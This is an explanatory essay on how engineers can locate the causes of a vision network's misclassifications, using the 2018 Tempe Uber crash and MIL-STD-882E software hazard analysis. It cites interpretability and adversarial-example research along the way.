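Snow is a circumstance in which the network fails, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, rather than a fault in the network. Attaoui and colleagues use "root cause" in much this sense, describing root causes as characteristics of the input images. Identifying such conditions is useful for safety because engineers can estimate how often they will arise and what harm might follow, but it doesn't show what, if anything, is wrong with the network.

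One of HUDD's clusters for the gaze network contained images of eyes looking straight ahead. The network had eight labels, such as "top left" and "bottom centre", but none meant "straight ahead". The cluster revealed a fault in the list of labels, which retraining with the same eight labels would not have corrected.

The two visible groups among the people the cargo vehicle missed also need different explanations. A clustering program might treat the groups alike, since fifteen people were photographed in snow and six at a distance. In the distant group, the pictures that reach the network contain too little information for a human to recognise anyone. These misses may therefore be part of the irreducible error for this camera and image size. If so, changing the weights could not reliably prevent them without causing more needless stops. If the network labels larger copies of the same photographs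 correctly, the engineer can attribute these misses to the image size.

For the other group, the engineer first has to establish that snow matters. Looking only at misses can mislead. If 18 of the 491 test images show people partly covered by snow, the network misses 15 of those 18, or 83%, but only 10 of the other 473, or 2%. If 200 images do, it misses 7.5% of the people in snow and 3.4% of the others, a much weaker pattern. CAFD includes a measure that takes hits into account. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify concepts in the training images, and calculates

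failure ratio = misclassified images containing the concept / all images containing the concept.

This would not have warned the developers about people lying in snow, because the training set had no such images to count.

The engineer can also edit the pictures, replacing the snow with bare ground and leaving the visible parts of each person unchanged. If the network then recognises most of the 15 people, snow helped to cause the misses. As a control, the engineer can replace the snow with sand. If the network still misses the people, it may have difficulty with people who are partly covered by any material.

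Even a clear result would locate the cause in the picture. The next hypothesis is that the training set lacks similar images. The engineer can test this in the same way as a shortage of kneeling people, by adding some snow pictures and retraining several times. Any retraining will change some other labels, so for the second half of the removal test, the engineer should check whether retraining with the snow pictures changes more of those labels than retraining without them. If the misses in snow end and the other labels change no more than usual, the engineer has located a cause in the training set, though not necessarily a fault.

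### Scoring individual neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) adapts a technique from ordinary debugging that counts how often each line of code runs in failed and successful tests. Lines that run mostly in failed tests are suspicious. DeepFault applies the same method to neurons, counting a neuron as active if its output exceeds a threshold.

One of its three formulas, called Ochiai, is

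suspiciousness = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *s*)),

where *F* is the total number of misclassified images, and *f* and *s* are the numbers of misclassified and correctly classified images for which the neuron was active. Suppose that a neuron in the cargo vehicle's network was active for 20 of the 25 misses and 60 of the 466 hits. Its score is 20 / √(25 × 80) ≈ 0.45. A neuron active for 20 misses and 400 hits scores only 20 / √(25 × 420) ≈ 0.20.

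Eniser and colleagues tested the scores by slightly altering correctly classified images to increase the activation of suspicious neurons. In one digit classifier, targeting the ten most suspicious neurons reduced accuracy on the altered images to between 20% and 23%, depending on the scoring formula, compared with 75% when they targeted ten random neurons. On a harder dataset, one formula did no better than random selection.

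This shows that exciting certain neurons can produce wrong labels, but not that those neurons caused the original wrong labels. A neuron that responds to snow would be active in the 15 snowy misses because the pictures contain snow, whether or not it caused the errors. The removal test would require changing the suspicious neurons, then checking whether the original misses end and whether the hits remain correct. Eniser and colleagues did not repair the neurons. They also acknowledge that identifying a single defective neuron "has limited value", because an output usually depends on many neurons.

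Hashemifar and colleagues try to address this by scoring connected pathways of neurons. Their best version had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. But they too generate new inputs that activate the suspicious parts, so the higher rate doesn't show that removing a pathway would end the original misclassifications.

### Changing features inside a network

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, offers more direct tests. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, which is rarely true of a single neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) run controlled experiments in which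 they identify a feature, change it without retraining the vision model, and observe the effect on the output.

If the cargo vehicle's network had a feature for snow, the engineer could turn it down while the network processed the 15 pictures. The feature would pass the removal test if this changed their labels to "person" and turning it down for the other images left their labels unchanged.

Engineers can easily misinterpret a feature, though. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that many vision models mix information from across the whole image, so the part of the picture where a feature is most active may not be what activated it. They describe a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth but in fact depended on eyes and a nose together, as in a roaring face. An engineer who named features by where they were most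 active could suppress the wrong one.

A single feature may also have little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the parts of an image that the features picked out generally weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence for the right label more than blurring random parts did. But it describes the individual features as "not necessarily standalone causal units". If several features carry the same evidence, removing one may change very little.

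*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) examines connections as well as features. It identifies circuits in vision transformers, a common type of image network, and uses them to steer the network. A circuit here is a small set of connections responsible for recognising a particular class. The paper's subjects include typographic attacks, in which writing placed in a picture misleads the network. Steering is good evidence that a circuit affects the output. To call the circuit the cause of a set of misclassifications, an engineer would also need to know how many of them steering corrected and how many other labels it changed.

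Li and colleagues' agent comes closest to doing all of this, since it traced wrong outputs to particular weights, edited those weights and restored most of the lost performance. But the researchers had damaged those networks after training, whereas the cargo vehicle's misses come from what its network learned. The features responsible for the misses may also help the network recognise other people.

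### Patterns that predict the right label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that suggests some mistakes do arise in this way. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. Many researchers had treated such mistakes as aberrations, perhaps caused by chance quirks of the training images. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the tiny alterations contained real information about the labels.

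The researchers picked a different label at random for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the pixels just enough for an ordinary network to label the picture "cat", and recorded "cat" as its reference label. To a person, the picture still showed a dog, so the label looked wrong. They then trained a new network on the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

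If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%. In a second version, the replacement label depended on the original one, so that every dog might become a "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then have learned the wrong answer for every category, but accuracy was still far above chance:

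| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues explain this by distinguishing useful patterns from robust ones. Let *y* be +1 for "person" and −1 for "vegetation", and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a pattern appears in picture *x*. The pattern is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. Suppose a faint texture measures +1 in pictures of people and −1 in pictures of vegetation, so the average is 1. If a small change can shift the measurement by 3, the average falls to −2 in the worst case, so the texture is useful but not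 robust. If a person's outline has the same initial measurements but the change can shift them by only 0.1, the average falls only to 0.9, so the outline is robust.

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. The network can therefore misclassify an altered image because it relies on a pattern that usually predicts the label correctly.

#### Replies to the experiment

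Two replies limit the conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns, and that training on them does not produce a good classifier. Some adversarial examples may therefore be closer to bugs in the ordinary sense. Gabriel Goh found that the first altered dataset leaked a small amount of information through robust patterns, so the 63.3% accuracy may be slightly higher than the fragile patterns alone would give. This objection applies less to the second dataset, because its robust patterns point to the wrong labels.

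Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reviews the discussion in the journal *Distill* and concludes that even the initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended the findings. Buckner also notes that removing the fragile patterns from training sets made networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples but less accurate on ordinary images.

Suppose the cargo vehicle's network relies on a faint clothing texture that snow hides. Removing that reliance would also turn some hits into misses, so the texture would fail the second half of the removal test even though it helped to explain the misses in snow. The test works well for a wrong divisor, because nothing depends on the divisor being wrong, but less well when one pattern is responsible for both successes and failures. An engineer can still call the texture a cause if changing it changes the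 label, but cannot treat it as a separate defect to remove.

The trade-off may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a mathematical example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate but fragile. In such a case the weakness comes from the training method, since a different method would have avoided it without losing accuracy.

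The experiment concerned deliberately altered pictures, but nobody tampered with the pictures of the 25 missed people. It shows that networks can use patterns people don't notice, but it doesn't show that such patterns caused these misses. It still gives the engineer a reason not to assume that the four unexplained misses are random just because they have nothing visible in common.

### Treating the patterns as artefacts

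Buckner argues that people have been too quick to sort such patterns into signal, which reflects the thing of interest, and noise, which is random. A pattern can also be an artefact, which can be useful for prediction but gets its form partly from how a device or program processed the input. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light is, but it would be wrong to think a bright disc was floating in the scene.

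Whether something is an artefact can depend on the purpose. Lens flares are a nuisance to most photographers, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in *Star Trek*. A pattern is also not an artefact merely because people can't see it. Some birds see real colour differences in plumage that most humans can't.

Buckner proposes three ways to investigate the patterns. Researchers could classify them and find out which design choices produce them. They could train different kinds of network on the same data, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to come from one method. They could also ask whether intervening on a pattern lets them control what they are studying.

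The first approach has already worked for some image-generating networks that produced faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced the patterns to how one operation moved across the image, and reduced or eliminated them by replacing that operation. This is close to passing the removal test, and the cause was a design choice that people could inspect.

The second approach needs some care in the case of the cargo vehicle. Small alterations that fool one network often fool others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the networks learning similar patterns from similar data. A pattern that several networks rely on may be a real feature of people, or it may come from the camera that supplied all the pictures, so the engineer would have to vary the camera as well as the network. The third approach suits science better than recognition, because a coat is good evidence of a person even though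 removing the coat does not remove the person from the track. Buckner accepts that requiring this kind of control may be too strict for some purposes.

Calling a pattern an artefact therefore does not settle whether the network has a fault, but it gives the engineer other places to look: the lens, the image compression and the operations inside the network. Suppose the network recognises people partly by marks that the camera's compression leaves around the edges of clothing. These marks may predict people well in the test, but they would be unreliable if grass broke up those edges or the army bought another camera.

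The engineer could test this on the person kneeling in the grass by photographing a similar scene with several cameras and with less compression. If the label changes consistently, the engineer has a possible cause to investigate. If it doesn't, and no feature or neuron passes the removal test, the engineer hasn't found the cause of the miss and should say so instead of calling the weights faulty.

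## Tracing how a wrong label led to harm: the 2018 Tempe crash

An engineer who has found no cause inside a network can still examine how the rest of the vehicle uses the network's labels. Investigators found several design problems in that part of the system after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

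The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software labelled Herzberg and what path it predicted for her.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
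|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
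| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. "Vehicle" was plainly a misclassification. "Bicycle" was closer, since she was pushing one, and "other" only meant that the software had not identified the object.

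Uber's classifier probably learned to assign these labels from examples, because developers normally train such classifiers that way. The NTSB mentions the industry's reliance on machine learning but does not explain how the classifier arrived at each label. Hand-written code may also have contributed to the switching between labels, because the software combined data from three kinds of sensor and favoured some sensors and more recent observations. The software's response to each label is clearer, because it followed rules that the investigators could describe.

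### Discarding her earlier positions

The software normally predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions. But whenever the label changed, it stopped using the positions recorded under the old label. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds in the timeline, the software gave a moving person a new label and therefore treated the person as a stationary object.

Those positions contained useful information. Herzberg had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and she was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so her sideways speed was roughly

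13.6 / 2.4 ≈ 5.7 feet per second,

a brisk walk. A program that kept her earlier positions could have estimated that speed and predicted that she would walk in front of the car, even without knowing what she was.

Discarding the positions was one problem with the predictions, and the software's assumption about where bicycles travel was probably another. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk about six feet. Yet the software kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane, where it expected a bicycle to go. The NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on more factors than its timeline shows.

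### Making no provision for people away from crossings

The software assigned likely goals to some objects, such as continuing along a lane. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not near a crossing. It could still use the person's movement to predict that they would cross, but only while it continuously labelled them a pedestrian.

The analysis in the NTSB's report states that the system could identify pedestrians away from crossings but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road there. This fits the report's detailed account of how the software predicted paths. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reports that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing, and one sentence in the NTSB's report does seem to support this. If that were true, the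 missing label would itself have come from a written rule, and there would be less reason to look for a learned mistake.

The label and the rule therefore together contributed to the crash. The software might have predicted Herzberg's path, even under the old rules, if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout. It might also have done so with the right label for a shorter time if it had been designed to expect people to cross anywhere.

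### Delaying hard braking

Uber's designers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber told the investigators that the delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

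When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even if it had reached the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² immediately, stopping would have taken

speed² / (2 × braking) = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

Hard braking within Uber's limits could therefore have made the impact less severe but not prevented it. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so reaching the full 7 m/s² would have taken 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. By a rough calculation, braking with this limit but without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which, also without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s.

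### Whether these rules were faults

In all these respects, the software did what its designers had specified. The mistakes therefore resemble the wrong weight limit in the lift's specification more than the missing equals sign in its code. An engineer can identify each rule and replace it, which nobody could do for the network's weights that produced the labels.

Some of the rules are easier to call mistakes than others. Discarding an object's past positions when its label changes is hard to defend, since a new label doesn't change where the object has been. Uber could also have foreseen that the rules needed to cover people who cross the road away from crossings. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people, and the operators' training used motorised dummies to prepare for them.

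The delay is harder to judge because needless hard braking can also cause crashes. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It was more critical of the decision not to brake hard when braking could lessen an impact but not prevent it, and concluded that this decision increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### The operator and the company

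The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the labels or the rules. It found that she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

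The investigators also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. Uber had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of road tests. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew of each vehicle from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at the operators. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

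In its findings, the NTSB listed the misclassification as one of the "functional limitations" whose risks Uber had failed to manage. This is close to what car engineers call a functional insufficiency. The investigators could conclude that Uber should have planned for misclassifications without finding a fault inside the classifier.

### What the later changes show

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got broadly similar results in a test with a real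 car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. This is good evidence that the crash could have been prevented without changing Uber's classifier.

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, after making several changes:

- The software kept an object's previous positions when its label changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road anywhere.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if that would only make an impact less severe.
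- Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on as an independent safeguard, much like an interlock.
- Two people rode in each vehicle, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and predicted her path, and that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB's final report adds that this would have prevented the crash.

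The result shows that the newer software as a whole worked in this case, but not how much the new rules contributed, because the software included other changes and also labelled Herzberg correctly. To isolate the effect of the rules, engineers would need to run them on the old sequence of labels and see when the car braked. Uber had added the delay to reduce false alarms, and it also reported no increase in the hard braking they cause. But it had gathered that evidence at 25 mph or less, and the car in Tempe was travelling much faster.

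### Looking around the classifier

For the cargo vehicle, the next step is to read the code that receives the network's labels. If the network labels someone "person" in several pictures and "vegetation" in the next, and the code acts only on the latest label, the vehicle would drive toward somebody it had already detected. That would be a design error in a specific part of the code, and correcting it could prevent harm even if nobody learned why the label changed. This fix might improve safety more than retraining the network, since a retrained network will also make mistakes.

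A wrong label is an error, and the surrounding design can stop it from becoming a failure. An engineer who asks only what caused the label will miss that part of the design. The engineer should record both the learned mistake and the programmed logic that acts on it, since correcting either might prevent the same accident.

But Tempe was one crash involving an experimental system with unusually weak safeguards, so it doesn't show that every learned mistake is accompanied by a faulty rule. The case of the person kneeling in the tall grass may be different. If the network labels that person "vegetation" in every picture, remembering earlier labels will not help. The rule allowing the cargo vehicle to drive through vegetation is not mistaken, because the vehicle could not do its job without it. The lack of any other way to detect people might still be a design error, but the wrong label alone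 would not prove it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Few cases are documented in as much detail as the Tempe crash. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press article on the website of the radio station 95.5 WSB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the system helped to identify targets and choose weapons.

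Press accounts mostly blame outdated information. In March, Reuters (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that old intelligence appeared to have been used, though it was unclear how. Media reports summarised in heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* say that a US database still listed the building as military and that Maven adopted the entry without verification. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that others missed an analyst's note and that computer systems did not exchange information. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports officials' criticism of over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

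None of these accounts establishes that a trained model misclassified the school. If the database entry was out of date, the software passed on an error in a record that somebody could have found and corrected. The case would then resemble Tempe because both lacked an effective check between a wrong label and the action that followed.

The Pentagon's findings might settle the matter. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that month that members of Congress were demanding them, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

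## Writing the cause into a MIL-STD-882E hazard record

The engineer investigating the cargo vehicle now has to enter the wrong divisor and the 25 remaining misses in the safety records. Of those misses, 15 involve snow, six involve distance and four are unexplained.

Under MIL-STD-882E, these findings go into a hazard tracking system, a database that follows each hazard from its discovery onwards. The Department of Defense requires the database to include the hazards, the mishaps they could lead to, the risk assessments, the possible and selected mitigation measures, each hazard's status, evidence that the risk has fallen and a record of who accepted the remaining risk. That list does not include the cause. Task 101 does require causal factors, but it applies only if the contract calls for it. A mandatory paragraph still requires engineers to record every contribution software makes to the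 system's risk, so the classifier has to appear somewhere.

The engineer's wording of the entry affects which mitigation measures the programme (the project developing the vehicle) chooses and how it checks that they work. If the entry gives the cause as a defect, the programme would look for one to remove, whereas if it says the network misclassifies people in snow, the programme would test the vehicle in snow.

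### The edition in force

The engineer first checks which edition applies. GlobalSpec lists the 2023 amendment, Change 1, as the active version, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex still used it in a May 2026 supplement to Air Force safety rules (AEDC, 2026). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, connect Change 1 with the Defense Department's plan for reducing harm to civilians. They also report that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a full revision, MIL-STD-882F, would require a working group's recommendation and a council's approval.

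An earlier attempt at a revision, drafted in January 2021, did cover machine learning. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the draft's cover letter, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality matrix for AI was still unfinished. Some military organisations have been working on their own methods. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, presents one from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command.

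The cargo vehicle's engineer therefore has to apply software provisions from 2012 to a trained network. Anyone who quotes the 2012 text in a record should check it against the amended edition. The programme may also have approved its own version of the tables, as AEDC did when it decided to treat Serious risks as High.

### How the standard describes causes

On a quick reading, the Department of Defense seems to assume that dangerous software behaviour comes from a mistake that someone can locate. Under paragraph 4.4.1 of MIL-STD-882E, hazard analysis identifies the "exact software contributors" to hazards and mishaps. Appendix B repeats the phrase and includes advice to identify "specific software errors" at the level of modules and functions. Table B-I grades the risk from "a software implementation or software design defect".

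The first two passages require less than they appear to. A contributor need not be a defect, and Appendix B's examples of specific errors include software that runs at the wrong time or "does not respond appropriately to system stimuli". A network that labels a person "vegetation" has responded inappropriately to a picture. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the network has failed as a component. An engineer can record that failure by naming the function that went wrong and the circumstances, without knowing the fault behind it or naming a weight.

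Table B-I is harder to read this way because it uses the word "defect". But it refers to a defect "occurring during normal or credible off-nominal operations or tests", and a design defect exists before the test, so what occurs during the test is a failure. The table's title also refers to causal factors in general, and Appendix B is guidance, so an engineer who knows of no defect can still use the table's criteria and explain why.

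Under other passages, a mechanism that triggers a hazard counts as a causal factor even if it isn't defective. The word "trigger" also fits the wrong label better than the weights, because the weights had been the same for months when the label "vegetation" made the vehicle drive on towards a particular person.

The standard's definition of software covers "computer instructions and computer data" that together enable a computer to do its work. Weights fit this definition because the network could not label anything without them, and they do a similar job to the settings and lookup tables that the definition was probably written for. If weights did not count as software, the standard's software requirements would cover the network's arithmetic but not the numbers that determine its labels.

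Training images stay on the developers' computers, and the vehicle runs without them. A gap in the images may explain why the software behaves as it does, but it is not part of the vehicle's software.

Counting the weights as software does not make them defective, however, because there is still no correct set to compare them with.

### Grading software by severity and control

The Department of Defense rates the risk of most hazards by combining the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. A mishap that could kill someone is catastrophic. Its risk is High if the probability is "occasional" or greater, Serious if "remote" and Medium if "improbable".

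Section 4.4 does not allow engineers to assess software on severity and probability alone, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers cannot base it on historical data, because most software is written for one application, and they cannot estimate software reliability as they would for hardware.

A trained classifier seems to weaken this argument, because the engineer has measured a miss rate of 25/491, or 5.1%. Few handwritten functions come with such a figure. But the rate depends on who is in the pictures. If 18 of the 491 images show people partly covered by snow, for example, the network misses 83% of those people and 2.1% of the others. If the vehicle moves to a place where one person in five is partly covered by snow, its miss rate becomes

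0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.021 ≈ 0.18,

or 18%, with the same weights. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, a 2024 conference paper from the engineering firm A-P-T Research, give a similar warning. They note that even a slight change in operating conditions can greatly alter a network's success rate.

Instead of probability, Section 4.4 uses the degree of control that the software has. Engineers assign each function to one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity of the mishap. This gives a software criticality index, which determines the level of rigor. For a catastrophic mishap, the results are:

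| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anything else to detect the danger and intervene | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or shows an operator information that calls for immediate action | 1 | The same |
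| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent protections | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's action | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
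| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | None |

The cargo vehicle could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. Its software decides whether to stop, and nothing else on the vehicle can detect a person and intervene, so the function is in software control category 1. Combined with the catastrophic severity, this gives it a software criticality index of 1.

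The index measures how much work the software needs, not how dangerous it is. Appendix B explains that a low number does not make a design unacceptable. But if the programme skips some of this work for a function with an index of 1, Table VI requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

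*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) examines how these steps apply to machine learning in Navy systems. It finds no reason to assign the severity, category or index differently. That seems right, since a vehicle that drives into someone does the same harm whether a programmer wrote the rule or a training procedure produced it. The difficulty is in doing the work that the index requires.

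### What code analysis can show about weights

Code analysis is the only task that an index of 1 requires and an index of 2 does not. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), lists questions for this analysis, including whether the code reflects a correct interpretation of the requirements, whether its equations are accurate, whether corrupted data could lead to wrong decisions, and whether the code contains unintended functions.

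Reviewers can answer these questions for the ordinary code around the network. By checking the equations against the thermal camera's specification, they could have found the wrong divisor before anyone tested the network. They can also check the weights as data, confirming that the vehicle loads the right file, reads the numbers in the right order and format, and does not start if the file is damaged.

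A reviewer can trace the requirement to stop for people as far as the network, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.85 and not 0.80. The reviewer also can't rule out unintended functions by reading the weights. If the network recognises people partly by the bare ground around their feet, that dependence is probably spread over many weights, none of which looks unusual.

The usual measures of thorough testing don't help either. Nagy and Sivapragasam mention modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the vehicle's code contains the line

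`if label == "person" or distance < 2: stop()`

where `distance` is how far away the nearest object is, in metres. One pair of tests would change only the label and another pair only the distance. If the vehicle stops when it should in all of them, the engineer has learned something useful about this line. But the network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single picture runs nearly all of them. The 466 hits and the 25 misses use essentially the same instructions, so a coverage tool would report almost the same result for both groups.

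Testing every possible input is also impossible in practice. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256^10,000 possible images, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a programme probably cannot complete all the tasks for a machine-learning function with an index of 1. According to Green, Nagy later drew up fourteen tasks for AI functions, covering their requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. A programme could use these tasks to supplement code analysis, but they would not reveal what each weight does.

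If software includes data, the analysis has to cover the network's weights, which determine its labels. A programme therefore can't claim to have completed the analysis just because its reviewers have read every line of the network's code. The engineer should record the analysis of the weights as incomplete.

#### Lowering the criticality index

The 2021 Navy papers suggest avoiding the problem by giving the network less control. Nagy and Sivapragasam use an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and a network recognises the recipient. Giving a package to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap. They recommend that developers first explain why the function needs machine learning, then document whether a person or conventional technology could check its output. For functions that could cause a catastrophic mishap, they aim for control category 3, which lowers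 the index to 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis.

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, apply the same idea to the same robots and also consider code checks "impractical for ML functions". They list each task, the part of the machine that performs it, and how a person could observe, predict and direct what the machine does. In the example, a user can look at the recipient on a screen and cancel the delivery. They argue that involving a human in a function lowers its criticality, so it no longer needs a code check.

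For a catastrophic mishap, giving an operator time to intervene moves a function from software control category 1 to category 2, but the software criticality index is still 1. The programme would therefore still have to analyse the code if somebody watched the cargo vehicle's video remotely with a stop button at hand. Category 3 requires more than time to intervene, including several independent protections for each hazardous condition.

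An operator can also provide little protection, as happened in Tempe. Nagy and Miller acknowledge part of this problem. They list overreliance among the possible causes of failure and call final approval meaningless if the user does not know enough to judge the algorithm's output. They also accept that a human check may not be feasible in some systems, in which case the programme may have to accept the risk.

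Lowering the index does not improve the network. It is justified when something else reliably prevents harm, but not when a programme adds a nominal operator to avoid an analysis it cannot do.

### Four ways to word the cause

#### "Defect in classifier"

This entry is the shortest and fits Table B-I most easily. It commits the programme to finding the defect, removing it and showing that it is gone. That is reasonable for the wrong divisor, but the entry should name the camera's software and give both the wrong and correct values so that someone can check the correction.

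For the other 25 misses, nobody knows of a defect to remove, so the entry could stay open indefinitely. More likely, the developers would retrain the network, see fewer misses and report that they had fixed the defect, even though nobody had identified one.

#### "Training data lack snow-covered people"

This entry is more specific, and it describes the training images accurately. It commits the programme to collecting pictures of people lying partly covered by snow, retraining the network and testing it again. Nagy and Miller include a lack of rare examples in a table of 31 possible root causes. The joint services' guide attributes most software defects to missing, wrong or unclear requirements, which is a reason to check whether the vehicle's data requirements ever mentioned snow.

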